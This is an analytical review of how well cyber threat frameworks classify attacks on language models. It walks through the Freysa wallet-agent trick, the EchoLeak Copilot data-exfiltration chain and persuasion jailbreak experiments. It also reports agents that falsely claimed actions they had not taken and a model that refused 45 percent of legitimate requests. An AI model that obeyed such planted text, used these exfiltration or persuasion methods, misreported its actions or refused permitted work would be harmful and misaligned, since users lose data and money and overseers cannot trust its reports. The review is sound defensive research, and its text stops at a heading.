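# Whether classic cybersecurity threat frameworks fit attacks on language model behavior

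## The frameworks, the attacks and four tests of fit

A threat framework is a shared scheme for describing how attackers break into computer systems. Security teams built the best-known frameworks before chatbots were a target, and now also use them to describe attacks that get a language model to act against its instructions. Many of these newer attacks contain no malicious code. The attacker writes text that the model acts on, such as a false claim of authority, a fictional frame, or an instruction left in a document the model will read. Behavioral subversion is a general name for making a model act against its instructions or training through the text it reads. How well frameworks made for break-ins describe it is an open question, which matters in practice because the label on an incident tends to determine who handles it and how.

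### What security teams use frameworks for

The most basic use of a framework is to provide a shared vocabulary. If two companies describe the same kind of intrusion in the same terms, each can learn from the other's report. A framework also helps with planning, since a team can go down the list of known methods and check which ones it has a defense against. Finally, it gives incident reports a fixed form, which makes them easier to count later.

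In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) distinguish threat-based frameworks, which catalog what attackers do, from frameworks that organize a company's own safety activities by function or by stage of development. They say a threat-based framework helps defenders understand the motives and methods of malicious actors and prepare for them. Such a framework covers only malicious actors, so it leaves out cases like a model leaking a file by accident.

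Three classic frameworks come up repeatedly. One is the kill chain, which Lockheed Martin, the American defense contractor, published in 2011. It models an attack as a sequence of stages, any of which a defender may interrupt. The company's analysts had in mind patient, well-funded espionage groups that send a malicious file, use it to install malware and then control the infected machine remotely.

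MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, maintains ATT&CK, a technique matrix that catalogs attackers' methods and groups them by aim. Its entries come from intrusions that investigators observed, at first mostly in corporate Windows networks. They cover both how an intruder gets in and what the intruder does afterward.

MITRE also runs the Common Weakness Enumeration, a list of the types of flaw that make software attackable. It describes mistakes in the product, not attackers. The entry for injection flaws, reproduced in stack.watch's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), covers software that builds a command from outside input without neutralizing the "special elements" in it, such as a quotation mark that ends one part of a command and starts another. According to the entry, software makes assumptions about what counts as data and what counts as control.

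The kill chain and ATT&CK include deceiving people, mostly as a way to gain initial access. For example, an employee opens an attachment, and the technical part of the intrusion follows. An attack on a language model may consist entirely of deception.

### One stream of text

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text before it, which is called the context window. When a company builds an assistant, the context window holds the company's instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and whatever the application has fetched to help answer it, such as web pages or emails. The application joins all this into one sequence, with markers showing where each piece begins and ends. Developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than a fetched page, but this is a learned tendency, so a sentence in an email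 can still work as an instruction.

Databases had a similar problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a careless program pastes them into its own query. Programmers solved this by sending the query and the user's input separately, so that the database never reads the input as a command. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces attacks on databases and on language models to the same root cause, the missing separation between instructions and input. But the database fix does not work for language models. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) reports the view of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that current models do not inherently distinguish data from instructions and only predict the next token, so some of the risk may never go away. The centre prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a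 program with legitimate powers that someone without those powers tricks into using them.

Prompt injection is attacker text that overrides the instructions of an application or its user. The programmer Simon Willison named it in September 2022, after SQL injection. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the application. In indirect injection, the text arrives in content that the model reads, and the user is usually the victim. Brodt and colleagues point out that indirect injection also scales, because one poisoned web page can reach every user whose application retrieves it.

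A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Jailbreaks and prompt injection often occur together, but either can occur alone. An email that gets an assistant to forward a file needs no jailbreak, because safety training doesn't forbid forwarding files. Brodt and colleagues use "jailbreaking" more broadly, to include getting past a prohibition that appears only in the system prompt. They also concede that people often confuse the two terms and that the boundary is often ill-defined.

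What an attacker gains depends on what the model can access. An agent is a language model that can act through tools such as email, a browser or a code interpreter. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week exercise in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts and file systems and could run commands on a computer. Some of the agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information or took destructive actions. The study was exploratory and reports eleven cases, so it doesn't estimate how often agents fail. It does show that a misleading message can lead an agent to delete a file, whereas a chatbot without tools would only produce bad text.

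### Physical, syntactic and semantic attacks

The idea of attacking a computer through meaning is older than language models. In *What Is Information Warfare?* (1995), the defense analyst Martin Libicki wrote that civilian systems are open to attack at three levels. A physical attack damages the equipment. A syntactic attack interferes with the movement of bits, which is what most people call hacking. A semantic attack affects the meaning of what a computer receives from elsewhere.

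He distinguished the last of these, the semantic attack, from ordinary hacking, which makes a system fail. A system under semantic attack keeps running, and its operators think it is running correctly, but its answers no longer match reality. In one of his examples, an attacker fools a nuclear plant's seismic sensors so that the plant shuts down for an earthquake that never happened. In another, someone sends false reports to a medical server that learns which drugs work from doctors' reports.

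Libicki did not worry much about this. Few such servers existed in 1995, and he expected safeguards like digital signatures and human oversight to be ready by the time there were more. Against ordinary hacking, he recommended that systems treat every input as data to parse and never as code to execute directly. Language models have made that advice hard to follow. An assistant parses an incoming email as data and runs no program in it, but the email can still change what the assistant does next.

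The security writer Bruce Schneier brought the distinction to a wider public in *The Third Wave of Network Attacks* (Schneier, 2000). He credited it to Libicki and opened with a hoax carried out without breaking into any system. On August 25, 2000, a press-release service received a forged email that appeared to come from the company Emulex. According to the email, the chief executive had resigned and the company would restate its earnings. The service published it without checking, news outlets passed it on, and the share price fell from $113 to $43, erasing $2.54 billion in market value for a few hours.

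Schneier defined semantic attacks as attacks on the way humans assign meaning to content, which moves the target from Libicki's machines to people. But he thought the danger was worse for computers, because a program cannot ask for the corroboration that a person would want before acting. The investors who lost most in the Emulex hoax, he noted, were those with preprogrammed sell orders. He also doubted that signatures and authentication would be enough, where Libicki had counted on them. (Schneier is one of the authors of *The Promptware Kill Chain*, which came out 26 years later.)

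A language model fits both versions of the idea because it is a program whose input is human prose. For such systems, a semantic attack works through what a message means to its reader rather than through a flaw in how code processes it. This definition doesn't depend on whether models grasp meaning. Reddy and Gujral (2025) say in *EchoLeak* that models predict tokens from statistical patterns and do not "understand" what they retrieve. The important property is that rewording the attack often leaves its effect intact. McHugh observes this in agents, where many different phrasings lead to the same tool call. A freely reworded SQL injection, by contrast, will make the database return an error.

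### Two cases

Freysa, an agent that guarded a cryptocurrency wallet in a public game, went live on November 22, 2024. Its instructions forbade it ever to send the money, and its developers gave it one tool for approving a transfer and another for rejecting one. Anybody could pay to send it a message, and whoever got it to approve a transfer would win the prize pool. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that the first message cost $10, the price rose by 0.78 percent with each message, and 70 percent of the fees went into the pool.

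195 people sent 482 messages. Some posed as security auditors, and one told the agent that paying out would build mutual trust between humans and machines. These attempts failed. Then a player known as p0pular.eth won $47,316.05 with a single message. According to Willison in *0xfreysa/agent*, a message cost $444.36 at that point.

Willison found a log in the site's source code that he took to be the winning conversation. In the message, the player falsely announced that the old session had ended and a new one, with administrator access, had begun. The player told the agent not to give refusals or explanations, restated its duty to protect the treasury, and redefined its tools so that the approval function applied to incoming money. Finally, the player offered to donate $100. The agent called the approval function, which paid out the whole pool.

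The players who failed had argued that the agent should break its rule. The winner left the rule in place but changed the function's meaning so that paying out counted as obeying the rule.

The OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024), an entry in its incident monitor, treats the payout as an unauthorized transfer and a harm to property. That is a little odd, since the contest's organizers had invited everyone to try. The case is still an unusually good example because the money was real and, as Willison noted, anyone could inspect both the prompt and the code. He is skeptical of such challenges when the organizers hide the prompt.

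EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies disclosed it on June 11. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives Aim Labs' account.

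The attacker only had to email an employee. The email's instructions were worded as if for the employee and never mentioned an AI, so they got past Microsoft's prompt injection classifier. The email was also long and repeated its instructions under headings on everyday office subjects, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve part of it when the employee asked about one of those subjects.

Once Copilot had retrieved the email, it followed the instructions, picking out the most sensitive information in its context window and writing it into the web address of an image. Copilot normally strips outside links from its answers, but the filter missed one way of writing them. The employee's browser then tried to load the image. A security policy limited which sites the browser could load images from, but the researchers got around that by routing the request through a Microsoft Teams service on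 the approved list. The request carried the data to the attacker's server. The email also included a line, presented as a compliance matter, that kept Copilot from citing the email as a source.

People call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The employee did have to ask Copilot a question at some point, which Reddy and Gujral list among the attacker's requirements. The attack relied mainly on persuasive office prose, but it also exploited failures in the link filter and the image policy that any web security engineer would recognize.

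Nobody seems to have used EchoLeak against a real target. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and the public vulnerability record reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists exploitation as "none". EchoLeak is therefore evidence of what was possible in a widely used product, but not of how often criminals carry out such attacks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar demonstration, ShadowLeak, in which hidden text in an email led ChatGPT's research agent to send inbox data to an outside address. The request came from the service's own servers, so the victim's company might have found no trace of it in its logs.

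### Four tests of fit

A framework can "fit" an attack in several senses, and it may fit in some but not in others.

*Coverage* is whether the framework has an entry for the attack. For Freysa, an analyst would look for one entry that fits the false announcement of administrator access and another that fits the redefined function. Coverage is easy to achieve if the entries are vague. Brodt and colleagues complain that "prompt injection" has become a catch-all for attacks with very different methods and results.

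*Discrimination* is whether the framework separates attacks that differ in who could carry them out, what they could damage or how they can be stopped. Freysa's attacker was the user, whereas EchoLeak's attacker had no access to Copilot and relied on someone else's question. A scheme that gives both attacks the same label and records nothing more leaves out information a defender needs. A framework can also draw too many distinctions. McHugh argues that labels should follow what the attacker is trying to bring about and ignore surface wording, since otherwise every paraphrase would count as a new attack.

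*Agreement* is whether two analysts, working separately, choose the same label. McHugh says they often cannot, and gives as an example a prompt that asks a chatbot to play an unrestricted character and a résumé with instructions hidden in white text on a white background: are these the same kind of thing? That is a practitioner's observation, with no measurement behind it. Measuring it takes some care, because analysts who use one label most of the time will often agree by luck. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

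κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which the analysts agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two analysts sort 100 attacks into prompt injections and jailbreaks, each calls 80 of them prompt injections, and they agree on 80 cases. That sounds respectable. But chance alone would produce agreement on 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), so kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than luck.

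These tests conflict. A framework with the single category "malicious input" would cover every attack in this field and produce perfect agreement, but it would be useless because it would not distinguish one attack from another. Finer categories distinguish more attacks but give analysts more borderline cases to disagree about.

*Usefulness* is whether the label points to a defense that works. Ravia gives an example from older security work. "Buffer overflow" names a family of flaws in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. Once engineers had a separate name for overflows on the stack, the region where a program keeps track of its running functions, they could develop a specific defense. It places a known value on the stack, and the program checks that value for damage before continuing. Ravia wants equally fine categories for attacks on AI applications. The history he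 cites is sound, but Aim sells protection against the category he proposes, which is a reason for some caution.

A label can also lead to the wrong defense. McHugh reports that the National Cyber Security Centre objects to the comparison with SQL injection because defenders who accept it will expect a clean fix like the one databases got, and may leave an assistant with too much access while they wait.

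There is still little direct evidence that better labels improve defense. McHugh cites an experiment by Giarrusso and colleagues in which giving GPT-5 a taxonomy of jailbreak techniques raised its detection of jailbreaks from 65.9 to 78.0 percent. The experiment did not test whether an analyst who has the right label chooses a better defense.

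## How persuasion and framing change what a model does

A separate category for false claims of authority is useful only if such claims change what models do. Researchers test this by sending a model two versions of the same request that differ in one social detail, such as who is asking. A persuasion attack is a message that gives the model a reason to comply, such as authority, urgency or an earlier commitment. These attacks work, but how well depends heavily on the wording and the model.

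### Seven principles and their controls

In 2024, Yi Zeng and colleagues compiled forty persuasion techniques from social science and used them to write jailbreaks for the models of the day. The main controlled experiment on more recent models is *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, PNAS, 2026). It tests seven principles of influence that the psychologist Robert Cialdini, one of the co-authors, had described in people.

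The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six substances, each a regulated drug or drug ingredient. All three models had reasoning switched on, so they wrote out some deliberation before answering. For each of seven principles of persuasion, the researchers wrote one persuasive prompt and one control prompt of similar length, tone and context. They ran each of the 252 combinations of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

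Compliance rose from 35.3 percent with the control prompts to 51.3 percent with the persuasive ones. This includes partial answers, which named the chemicals but left out quantities or temperatures. Another language model graded the responses. Meincke and colleagues compared its scores with those of two human raters and report a correlation of about 0.73. The raters scored a random sample of 70 conversations, according to *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026).

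The 35 percent baseline partly reflects how the researchers chose the substances. They picked ones that models in a pilot neither always refused nor always helped with, because persuasion can't make a visible difference at either extreme. The gap between the two conditions is therefore the informative number, and the absolute rates don't measure how often these models help with drug synthesis in general.

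| Principle | What the persuasive version changed | Control | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous scientist asks, instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | An easier, related request comes first | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | The user praises the model's explanations | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has written out notes for the model by hand, instead of photographing them | 24% | 31% |
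| Scarcity | The request includes a countdown to a system restart | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | The user adds that students commonly look for different methods | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | A sister asks, instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% |

All seven differences were statistically significant. Each of the 21 pairings of a model with a principle moved in the expected direction, 19 of them significantly. The ranking of the principles is much less informative, because each principle was tested with a single pair of prompts, and Meincke and colleagues warn that the size of the effect varied a lot with the wording. The reciprocity prompts, for instance, differed in whether the user had copied some notes by hand or photographed them, and copying notes is a small favor.

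An earlier version of the work, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), found a bigger effect in 28,000 conversations with an older model, GPT-4o mini. The published paper reports that GPT-4o mini complied 33.4 percent of the time without persuasion and 72.1 percent with it. Newer models probably resist persuasion better, but some of the drop may come from the harder task, because half of the earlier experiment used a much milder request, for the model to insult the user.

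Crude appeals can also backfire. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance rates "plummet" when newer models detect a persuasion tactic. To test time pressure, they had to hide the countdown in a long list of dull system data. The 51.3 percent figure therefore describes appeals that they had, in at least one case, tuned to escape notice.

### The authority appeal as a third case

The Freysa attack combined persuasion with redefining a tool, and EchoLeak combined it with exploiting a gap in a link filter. The authority prompt from the PNAS experiment used only persuasion, so it makes a good third case for testing the frameworks.

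The attacker is an ordinary user with a chat window. The message describes an imagined scene in which the model is a chemistry student, with a famous scientist and a stranger standing nearby. One of them asks the student how to make a restricted substance. The models complied 25 percent of the time when the stranger asked, which was the control condition, and 35 percent of the time when the scientist asked, which was the attack. Each figure pools 9,000 conversations. Both versions mention the scientist and set the same scene, so the ten-point gap must come from who asks.

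The scientist in the scene died in 1934, so no model with general knowledge could mistake it for a real credential, but the authority in it still made a difference. The 2025 study used a more ordinary authority claim, in which the user said that a world-famous AI developer had promised the model would help. In the control, the promise came from someone who knew nothing about AI. GPT-4o mini complied with the request to insult the user in 32 percent of control conversations and 72 percent of those that cited the developer. An analyst might file the scientist and developer prompts together under "authority", although the developer prompt makes a claim about the real world and the scientist prompt is openly fiction.

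In Meincke and colleagues' example, the control for the commitment principle is the bare question, with no scene around it. Models complied with that 47 percent of the time, more often than they did for the scientist, so an attacker facing these models would have done better to ask plainly. The experiment shows that authority matters inside the scene, but it gives no reason to think that the whole message, scene included, is an effective jailbreak.

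### Why it might happen

These experiments measure how a model's output changes when its input text changes, not why it changes. Meincke and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they offer a two-part conjecture.

Part of the explanation is imitation. Models learn to predict text that people wrote, and in that text people defer to experts, return favors and stick to what they have already agreed to. A model can learn these patterns along with the grammar. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that models became more likely to comply when the prompt cited a survey of people, but that a survey of AIs had no effect. This fits the imitation account, because human writing contains few examples of anyone deferring to a poll of machines. However, the claim comes from an interview and has no published rates to support it.

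The other part is training to be helpful. After the first round of training, companies adjust a model using ratings from people, who tend to prefer polite and cooperative answers. Safety training instead teaches the model to refuse some requests. A friendly or official-sounding frame may make a forbidden request look more like the many requests the model got good ratings for answering.

A third explanation, which relies less on social psychology, is that models mistakenly accept descriptions of their situation that they cannot or do not check. Companies want one model to serve as a tutor, a hospital assistant or a game character, and the right answer often depends on the role. For example, a question about overdose thresholds should get a different answer in a tool for nurses than in an app for teenagers. The model learns its situation mostly from the context window, so a false description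 can change its behavior in the same way as a true one. Freysa's winner succeeded in roughly this way, by announcing a new session with new rules.

The PNAS experiment can't separate these explanations because it tested only finished commercial models. Comparing the same model before and after helpfulness training would give better evidence. Meincke and colleagues also infer that the susceptibility lies "below the surface of explicit reasoning", since it persisted in models that deliberate. But they ran every model with reasoning on, so the main study has no reasoning-off condition for comparison.

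The commitment result also has a rival explanation. By the time the model reached the forbidden question, its context window already held a full answer to a similar chemistry question, so it might have continued that pattern without anything resembling a wish to be consistent.

### What agents do with their tools

In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) tested whether citing an earlier agreement makes an agent more likely to take an unauthorized action. The October experiment used agents built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. An agent prepares a brief for its user and agrees to help another agent check it. The other agent, which is hostile, later asks for the brief to be sent to outsiders, which the user has not approved. The agreement and the request are identical in both conditions, but in one the hostile agent cites the agreement as a reason to go ahead.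 The first agent requested the unauthorized release in 26 of 60 runs (43.3 percent) without that argument and in 58 of 60 (96.7 percent) with it.

This is stronger evidence for a commitment effect than the chemistry prompts provide, but it isn't conclusive. The control replaced the appeal with a sentence asking the agent to review the proposal on its merits, which may have prompted some caution. In another 60 runs with no earlier agreement, the agent asked for the release every time. The appeal may therefore have canceled caution that the rest of the control condition had created. Boots claims only that the wording had an effect, without settling on a mechanism.

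The same experiment also tested the effect of adding a claim of authority, but the results were almost uninformative. With or without the claim, one kind of error never occurred and the other always did, leaving no room to detect an effect in either direction.

Boots also tested defenses, and the results bear on whether an attack's label points to a useful defense. Showing the agent where each claim in a report had come from raised violations from 47.5 to 76.3 percent. Instructing it to check the evidence and the limits of its permission, and giving it trusted results of the evidence check, lowered them to 15 percent. Throughout these tests, a gate outside the model enforced the real permissions, whatever the agent requested.

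Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested persuasion in indirect prompt injection. They planted text in copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn, and gave agents ordinary tasks on them. Each planted text combined one of Cialdini's seven principles with one of five known ways of manipulating models, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. Across 18 tasks, this made 630 combinations for each of six models. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the planted button or link.

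Agents clicked in 948 of 3,780 runs, or 25 percent, with a range from 13 percent for GPT-5 to 43 percent for DeepSeek-R1. A low rate can reflect limited ability rather than good judgment. LLaMA 4 Maverick clicked in only 17 percent of runs, but it could complete only 22 percent of its ordinary tasks, so it may often have been unable to find the button.

Every planted text in the benchmark's main set uses some persuasion principle, so the benchmark is better at comparing attacks than at showing what persuasion adds. The differences between principles were modest. Social proof accounted for 18.1 percent of the successful attacks and unity for 10.4 percent, while an even split would give each principle about 14 percent. Presentation mattered more. Buttons worked more than three times as well as links, and wording that mentioned the agent's task raised success by up to nearly six times.

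Social proof also shows how little a principle's name predicts about its effect. It did well in the PNAS experiment and came first among the principles in TRAP. But a November follow-up, *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026), compared one service publishing an unsupported claim with several services repeating it. The agent wrongly marked the claim as verified in 75.0 percent of cases with one publisher and 78.3 percent with several, a difference too small to count as an effect. However, the baseline was already high, and the study tested a small model doing paperwork, a very different task from a chatbot answering a chemistry question.

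The most realistic of these tests is also from November. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) built a simulated set of phone and computer apps and put an agent in charge of a user's money, messages and passwords. An attacker, played by GPT-5.4, poses as someone the user trusts. The attacker can only send messages, not alter the system prompt or tool outputs. An attack succeeds if the agent makes an unauthorized payment or leaks credentials or other sensitive information. The researchers determine this from the system's logs, not from what the agent says it did.

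Agents often claimed to have done things they hadn't, such as calling the police. One model, GLM-5, made more of these false claims after the researchers added safety instructions to its system prompt, even though attacks on it succeeded less often.

In the 160 Chinese tasks, attack success rates ranged from 16.9 percent against GPT-6 to 84.3 percent against Qwen3-8B. In the 160 English tasks, which the researchers did not run on GPT-6, they ranged from 38.8 to 94.4 percent. The models' rankings also differed between the two languages. Against GPT-5.4, 18.1 percent of the Chinese attacks and 43.1 percent of the English ones succeeded.

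SEA has no neutral version of its attacks, so it can't measure how much of this is due to persuasion. In harmless versions of the tasks, where a real contact made a legitimate request, most models complied more than 86 percent of the time and rarely checked first. Some of the failures may therefore reflect a general readiness to do what messages ask. GPT-5.4, by contrast, refused 45 percent of the legitimate requests, so its low failure rate in Chinese is partly due to indiscriminate refusal.

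He and colleagues also report that successful attacks rose sharply once agents had no working way to verify a story, and they consider verification the main defense. But the difficulty level that removed verification also gave the attacker far more information about the victim. Agents that could verify claims checked only about 14.5 percent of them on average.

A second round of attacks added overt commands to ignore the safety rules. This raised the success rate from 18.1 to 68.8 percent against GPT-5.4 and from 16.9 to 42.5 percent against GPT-6. The rate against Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 35.0 to 15.6 percent, apparently because the commands made the model more cautious. When GPT-5.4 had a safety instruction in its system prompt, only 0.6 percent of the purely social attacks succeeded, but 45.0 percent of those with added commands did. This is good evidence for classifying the two types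 separately, since a defense that nearly eliminates one can leave the other largely intact.

### Attacks spread over several turns

SEA's attackers rarely open with the request they want granted. A typical plan starts by asking for $50 for parking and works up to a $3,000 deposit for surgery, with small talk in between. If the agent refuses, the attacker changes approach, for instance from urgency to an emotional appeal. He et al. found that agents tended to judge each payment separately and kept no running total, so a small first payment made later ones easier to get.

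In a multi-turn attack, each request looks small and the harm lies in the sequence. Crescendo, a well-known jailbreak method, works this way. The attacker begins with an innocent question about a subject and then repeatedly asks the model to build on its last answer. No single message has to contain anything a filter would stop. The commitment test in the PNAS study is a two-request example, and it produced the largest gap of the seven tests.

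Gradual escalation also affects how much an attacker gets. When the SEA attackers added overt commands, they succeeded more often against most models but usually stole less. The average loss for Qwen3-8B dropped from ¥3,536 to ¥891 per task because the command interrupted the escalation, and the agent either paid a small sum early or refused altogether. Judged by success rate alone, the combined attack would look more dangerous.

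Splitting a request over several messages isn't enough by itself, though. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (2026) describes experiments where reasoning models tried to persuade other models to give harmful answers. When the researchers put the harmful requests to the target models directly, DeepSeek-V3, the most compliant by one measure, gave an answer with the maximum harm score only 4.28 percent of the time. When they gave the attacker's role and the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the reasoning step, only four of 900 replies reached the maximum. The attacker seems to have to plan the conversation and adapt to the replies.

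An analyst may therefore be unable to label the messages individually. A request for $50 for parking counts as an attack only because of what follows it.

### Robustness figures for current models

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The figures have improved quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its jailbreak tests for cyberattack assistance, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 system card adds that the improvement holds over longer interactions, which is relevant to multi-turn attacks.

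How often prompt injection succeeds depends heavily on the channel. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's August results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks, generated by an automated attacker, and 3.77 percent of indirect attacks.

According to Anthropic's September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model mishandled harmful requests in a single message somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in longer conversations. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also found that the model behaved much like the previous version over several turns. Mythos 5.1 has since been followed by Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the newer model's card in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

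No single percentage can sum up a model's robustness, because the success rate of attacks depends on the environment, the number of attempts and the safeguards. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found that a prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6 percent without extra safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

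If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance, the probability of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.178)ⁿ,

which passes 78.6 percent at the eighth attempt. The measured rate had got no higher than that after 200. This suggests that some of the test scenarios give way quickly while others hold out almost indefinitely, so an attacker who keeps failing may gain more from changing the situation than from trying again.

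None of these developer figures isolates persuasion. A refusal rate over a set of jailbreaks combines all the kinds of attack in the set, so a company that wanted to know whether its model is susceptible to false authority would need matched controls like those in the PNAS study. Among current models, the closest to a direct measurement is SEA's result for GPT-6, which was 16.9 percent against social pressure alone, in Chinese.

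### Whether "persuasion" is the right word

Persuading someone normally means changing their mind, and the names of Cialdini's principles refer to human motives, such as wanting to appear consistent or liking people who flatter us. A model may not have these motives, so an analyst who writes "the model deferred to authority" in an incident report is recording a guess about the model's inner workings as if it were an observation.

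Meincke and colleagues conclude that "LLMs exhibit parahuman psychology," where "parahuman" means that the models behave as if they had human motives. In the same passage they say that models lack subjective experience and understanding. Both statements can be true, but "psychology" is a strong word for a difference in response rates.

One reply is to define the mental term by a measurement. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) does this in 4,400 simulations of small social networks, in which some agents have orders to promote a position. After each round the researchers put a question with seven possible answers to the other agents, ranging from opposition to support. They record the probability pₖ that the model assigns to each answer k and define the agent's belief as

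b = Σ pₖ (k − 1) / 6,

which runs from 0 for complete opposition to 1 for complete support. A rise in b counts as a change of belief, whatever is going on inside the model. The measure picks up something that the agents' own words do not, since they rarely mentioned the shifts that it detected. A skeptic can fairly answer that "belief" is now just a name for a weighted average. But that is harmless as long as nobody forgets the definition.

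The other reply suits classification better because it applies the word to the text rather than the model. In Boots's October paper, "authority" and "commitment" name possible routes of influence, without assuming that an agent feels trust or duty. Whether or not the model complies, a message counts as an attempt if the sender has an adversarial purpose, misrepresents something that matters to the task, and relies on a social cue to exploit the misrepresentation. If the model does comply, it takes a controlled comparison to determine whether the cue was the reason.

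This reply seems right for labeling attacks. Anyone can see that the request in the authority appeal comes from a famous scientist, even without a theory of why the appeal works. But the reply does not justify treating a list of things that sway people as a list of things that sway models. The null result for apparent agreement and the reported failure of the survey of AIs are both reasons to doubt that step.

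The sender's purpose remains hard to establish from the text. An honest colleague might remind an agent of an earlier agreement in exactly the words an attacker would use, and might also be mistaken about what the agreement covered. Boots leaves the classification undecided when the evidence doesn't establish the purpose, which will often be the case when an analyst has only the message.

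## Kill chains and the attack as a sequence of stages

A kill chain describes an attack as an ordered series of steps, so an analyst can use it without deciding what the sender of any one message intended. This should suit attacks whose harm comes from the sequence of steps, but the classic stages fit attacks on language models poorly. Newer chains fit better but lose most of the benefit of putting the stages in order.

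### Seven stages, each of them necessary

The term "kill chain" comes from military targeting. American doctrine lists six steps, from finding a target to assessing the damage, and a failure at any step interrupts the process. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin applied the idea to computer espionage from the defender's side.

The attacker researches the target (reconnaissance), packs a backdoor and an exploit into an innocent-looking file (weaponization) and sends it (delivery). The file runs the attacker's code, usually through a software flaw but sometimes by fooling the user (exploitation). That code puts the backdoor on the machine (installation), and the backdoor connects to the attacker's server to receive commands (command and control). Only then can the attacker steal data or do whatever else the intrusion was for (actions on objectives).

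Because the attacker has to get through every stage, "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary." The paper lists 22 defenses across all seven stages. It also explains why seeing one attack helps a defender against the next. Attackers reuse tools and servers because replacing them is expensive, and defenders can use anything repeated to detect them.

Lockheed Martin's experience in March 2009 shows how this works. Five people received an email about an aerospace conference, with a PDF that would install a backdoor. A similar email followed a day later. The third, on March 23, carried a PowerPoint file about celebrities without makeup that exploited a flaw neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about. The defenders still blocked it because the attacker had connected from the same internet address as in the second attempt, had hidden the program with the same simple encryption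 method, and was trying to install the same backdoor.

### Freysa and the authority appeal in seven stages

Neither Freysa's winner nor the user who invokes a famous scientist fills in all seven rows.

| Stage | Freysa | Authority appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Probably reading the public prompt and code | None needed |
| Weaponization | Writing the message | Writing the scene |
| Delivery | Paying to send it | Typing it into the chat |
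| Exploitation | The agent accepts the new meaning of its function | The model answers |
| Installation | Empty | Empty |
| Command and control | Empty | Empty |
| Actions on objectives | The agent calls the function and pays out | The same answer |

The empty rows describe the attack accurately. Hutchins and colleagues define an intrusion as getting a payload across a trusted boundary, establishing a presence inside and acting from there. Freysa's winner never established a presence, so an analyst is right to leave installation blank.

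The merged rows cause more trouble. In Freysa, one message and one reply cover everything from delivery to theft. A defender could still put a check between the agent's decision and the payment, such as a spending limit in ordinary code. The authority appeal leaves no such gap, because the answer that shows the model has given in is also what the attacker wanted. A filter could check that answer before the user sees it, but it would have no earlier sign of an attack to go on.

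The defender therefore has fewer layers of defense. Suppose each stage has a defense that stops half of all attempts, and that the defenses fail independently. An attack that must pass k of them succeeds with probability (1/2)ᵏ, which is 1 in 128 for seven stages and 1 in 8 for the three that take place inside Freysa's game. Eight of the 22 defenses in the Lockheed Martin paper belong to the two stages that are empty here, installation and command and control. Command and control has five, more than any other stage.

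The defender also loses the traces that made the 2009 defense possible, such as a backdoor's fingerprint, which software can match, or a server's address. A persuasive message has neither, and an attacker can usually rewrite it and try again at almost no cost. (Freysa was unusual in charging for each try.) A defender could still look for the trick itself, such as a user redefining a tool, but that requires a description of how the text influences the model, which none of the seven stages provides.

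The kill chain's seven stages don't describe an attack that escalates over many messages. Such an attack has a sequence, but each new message repeats the delivery stage.

### The promptware kill chain

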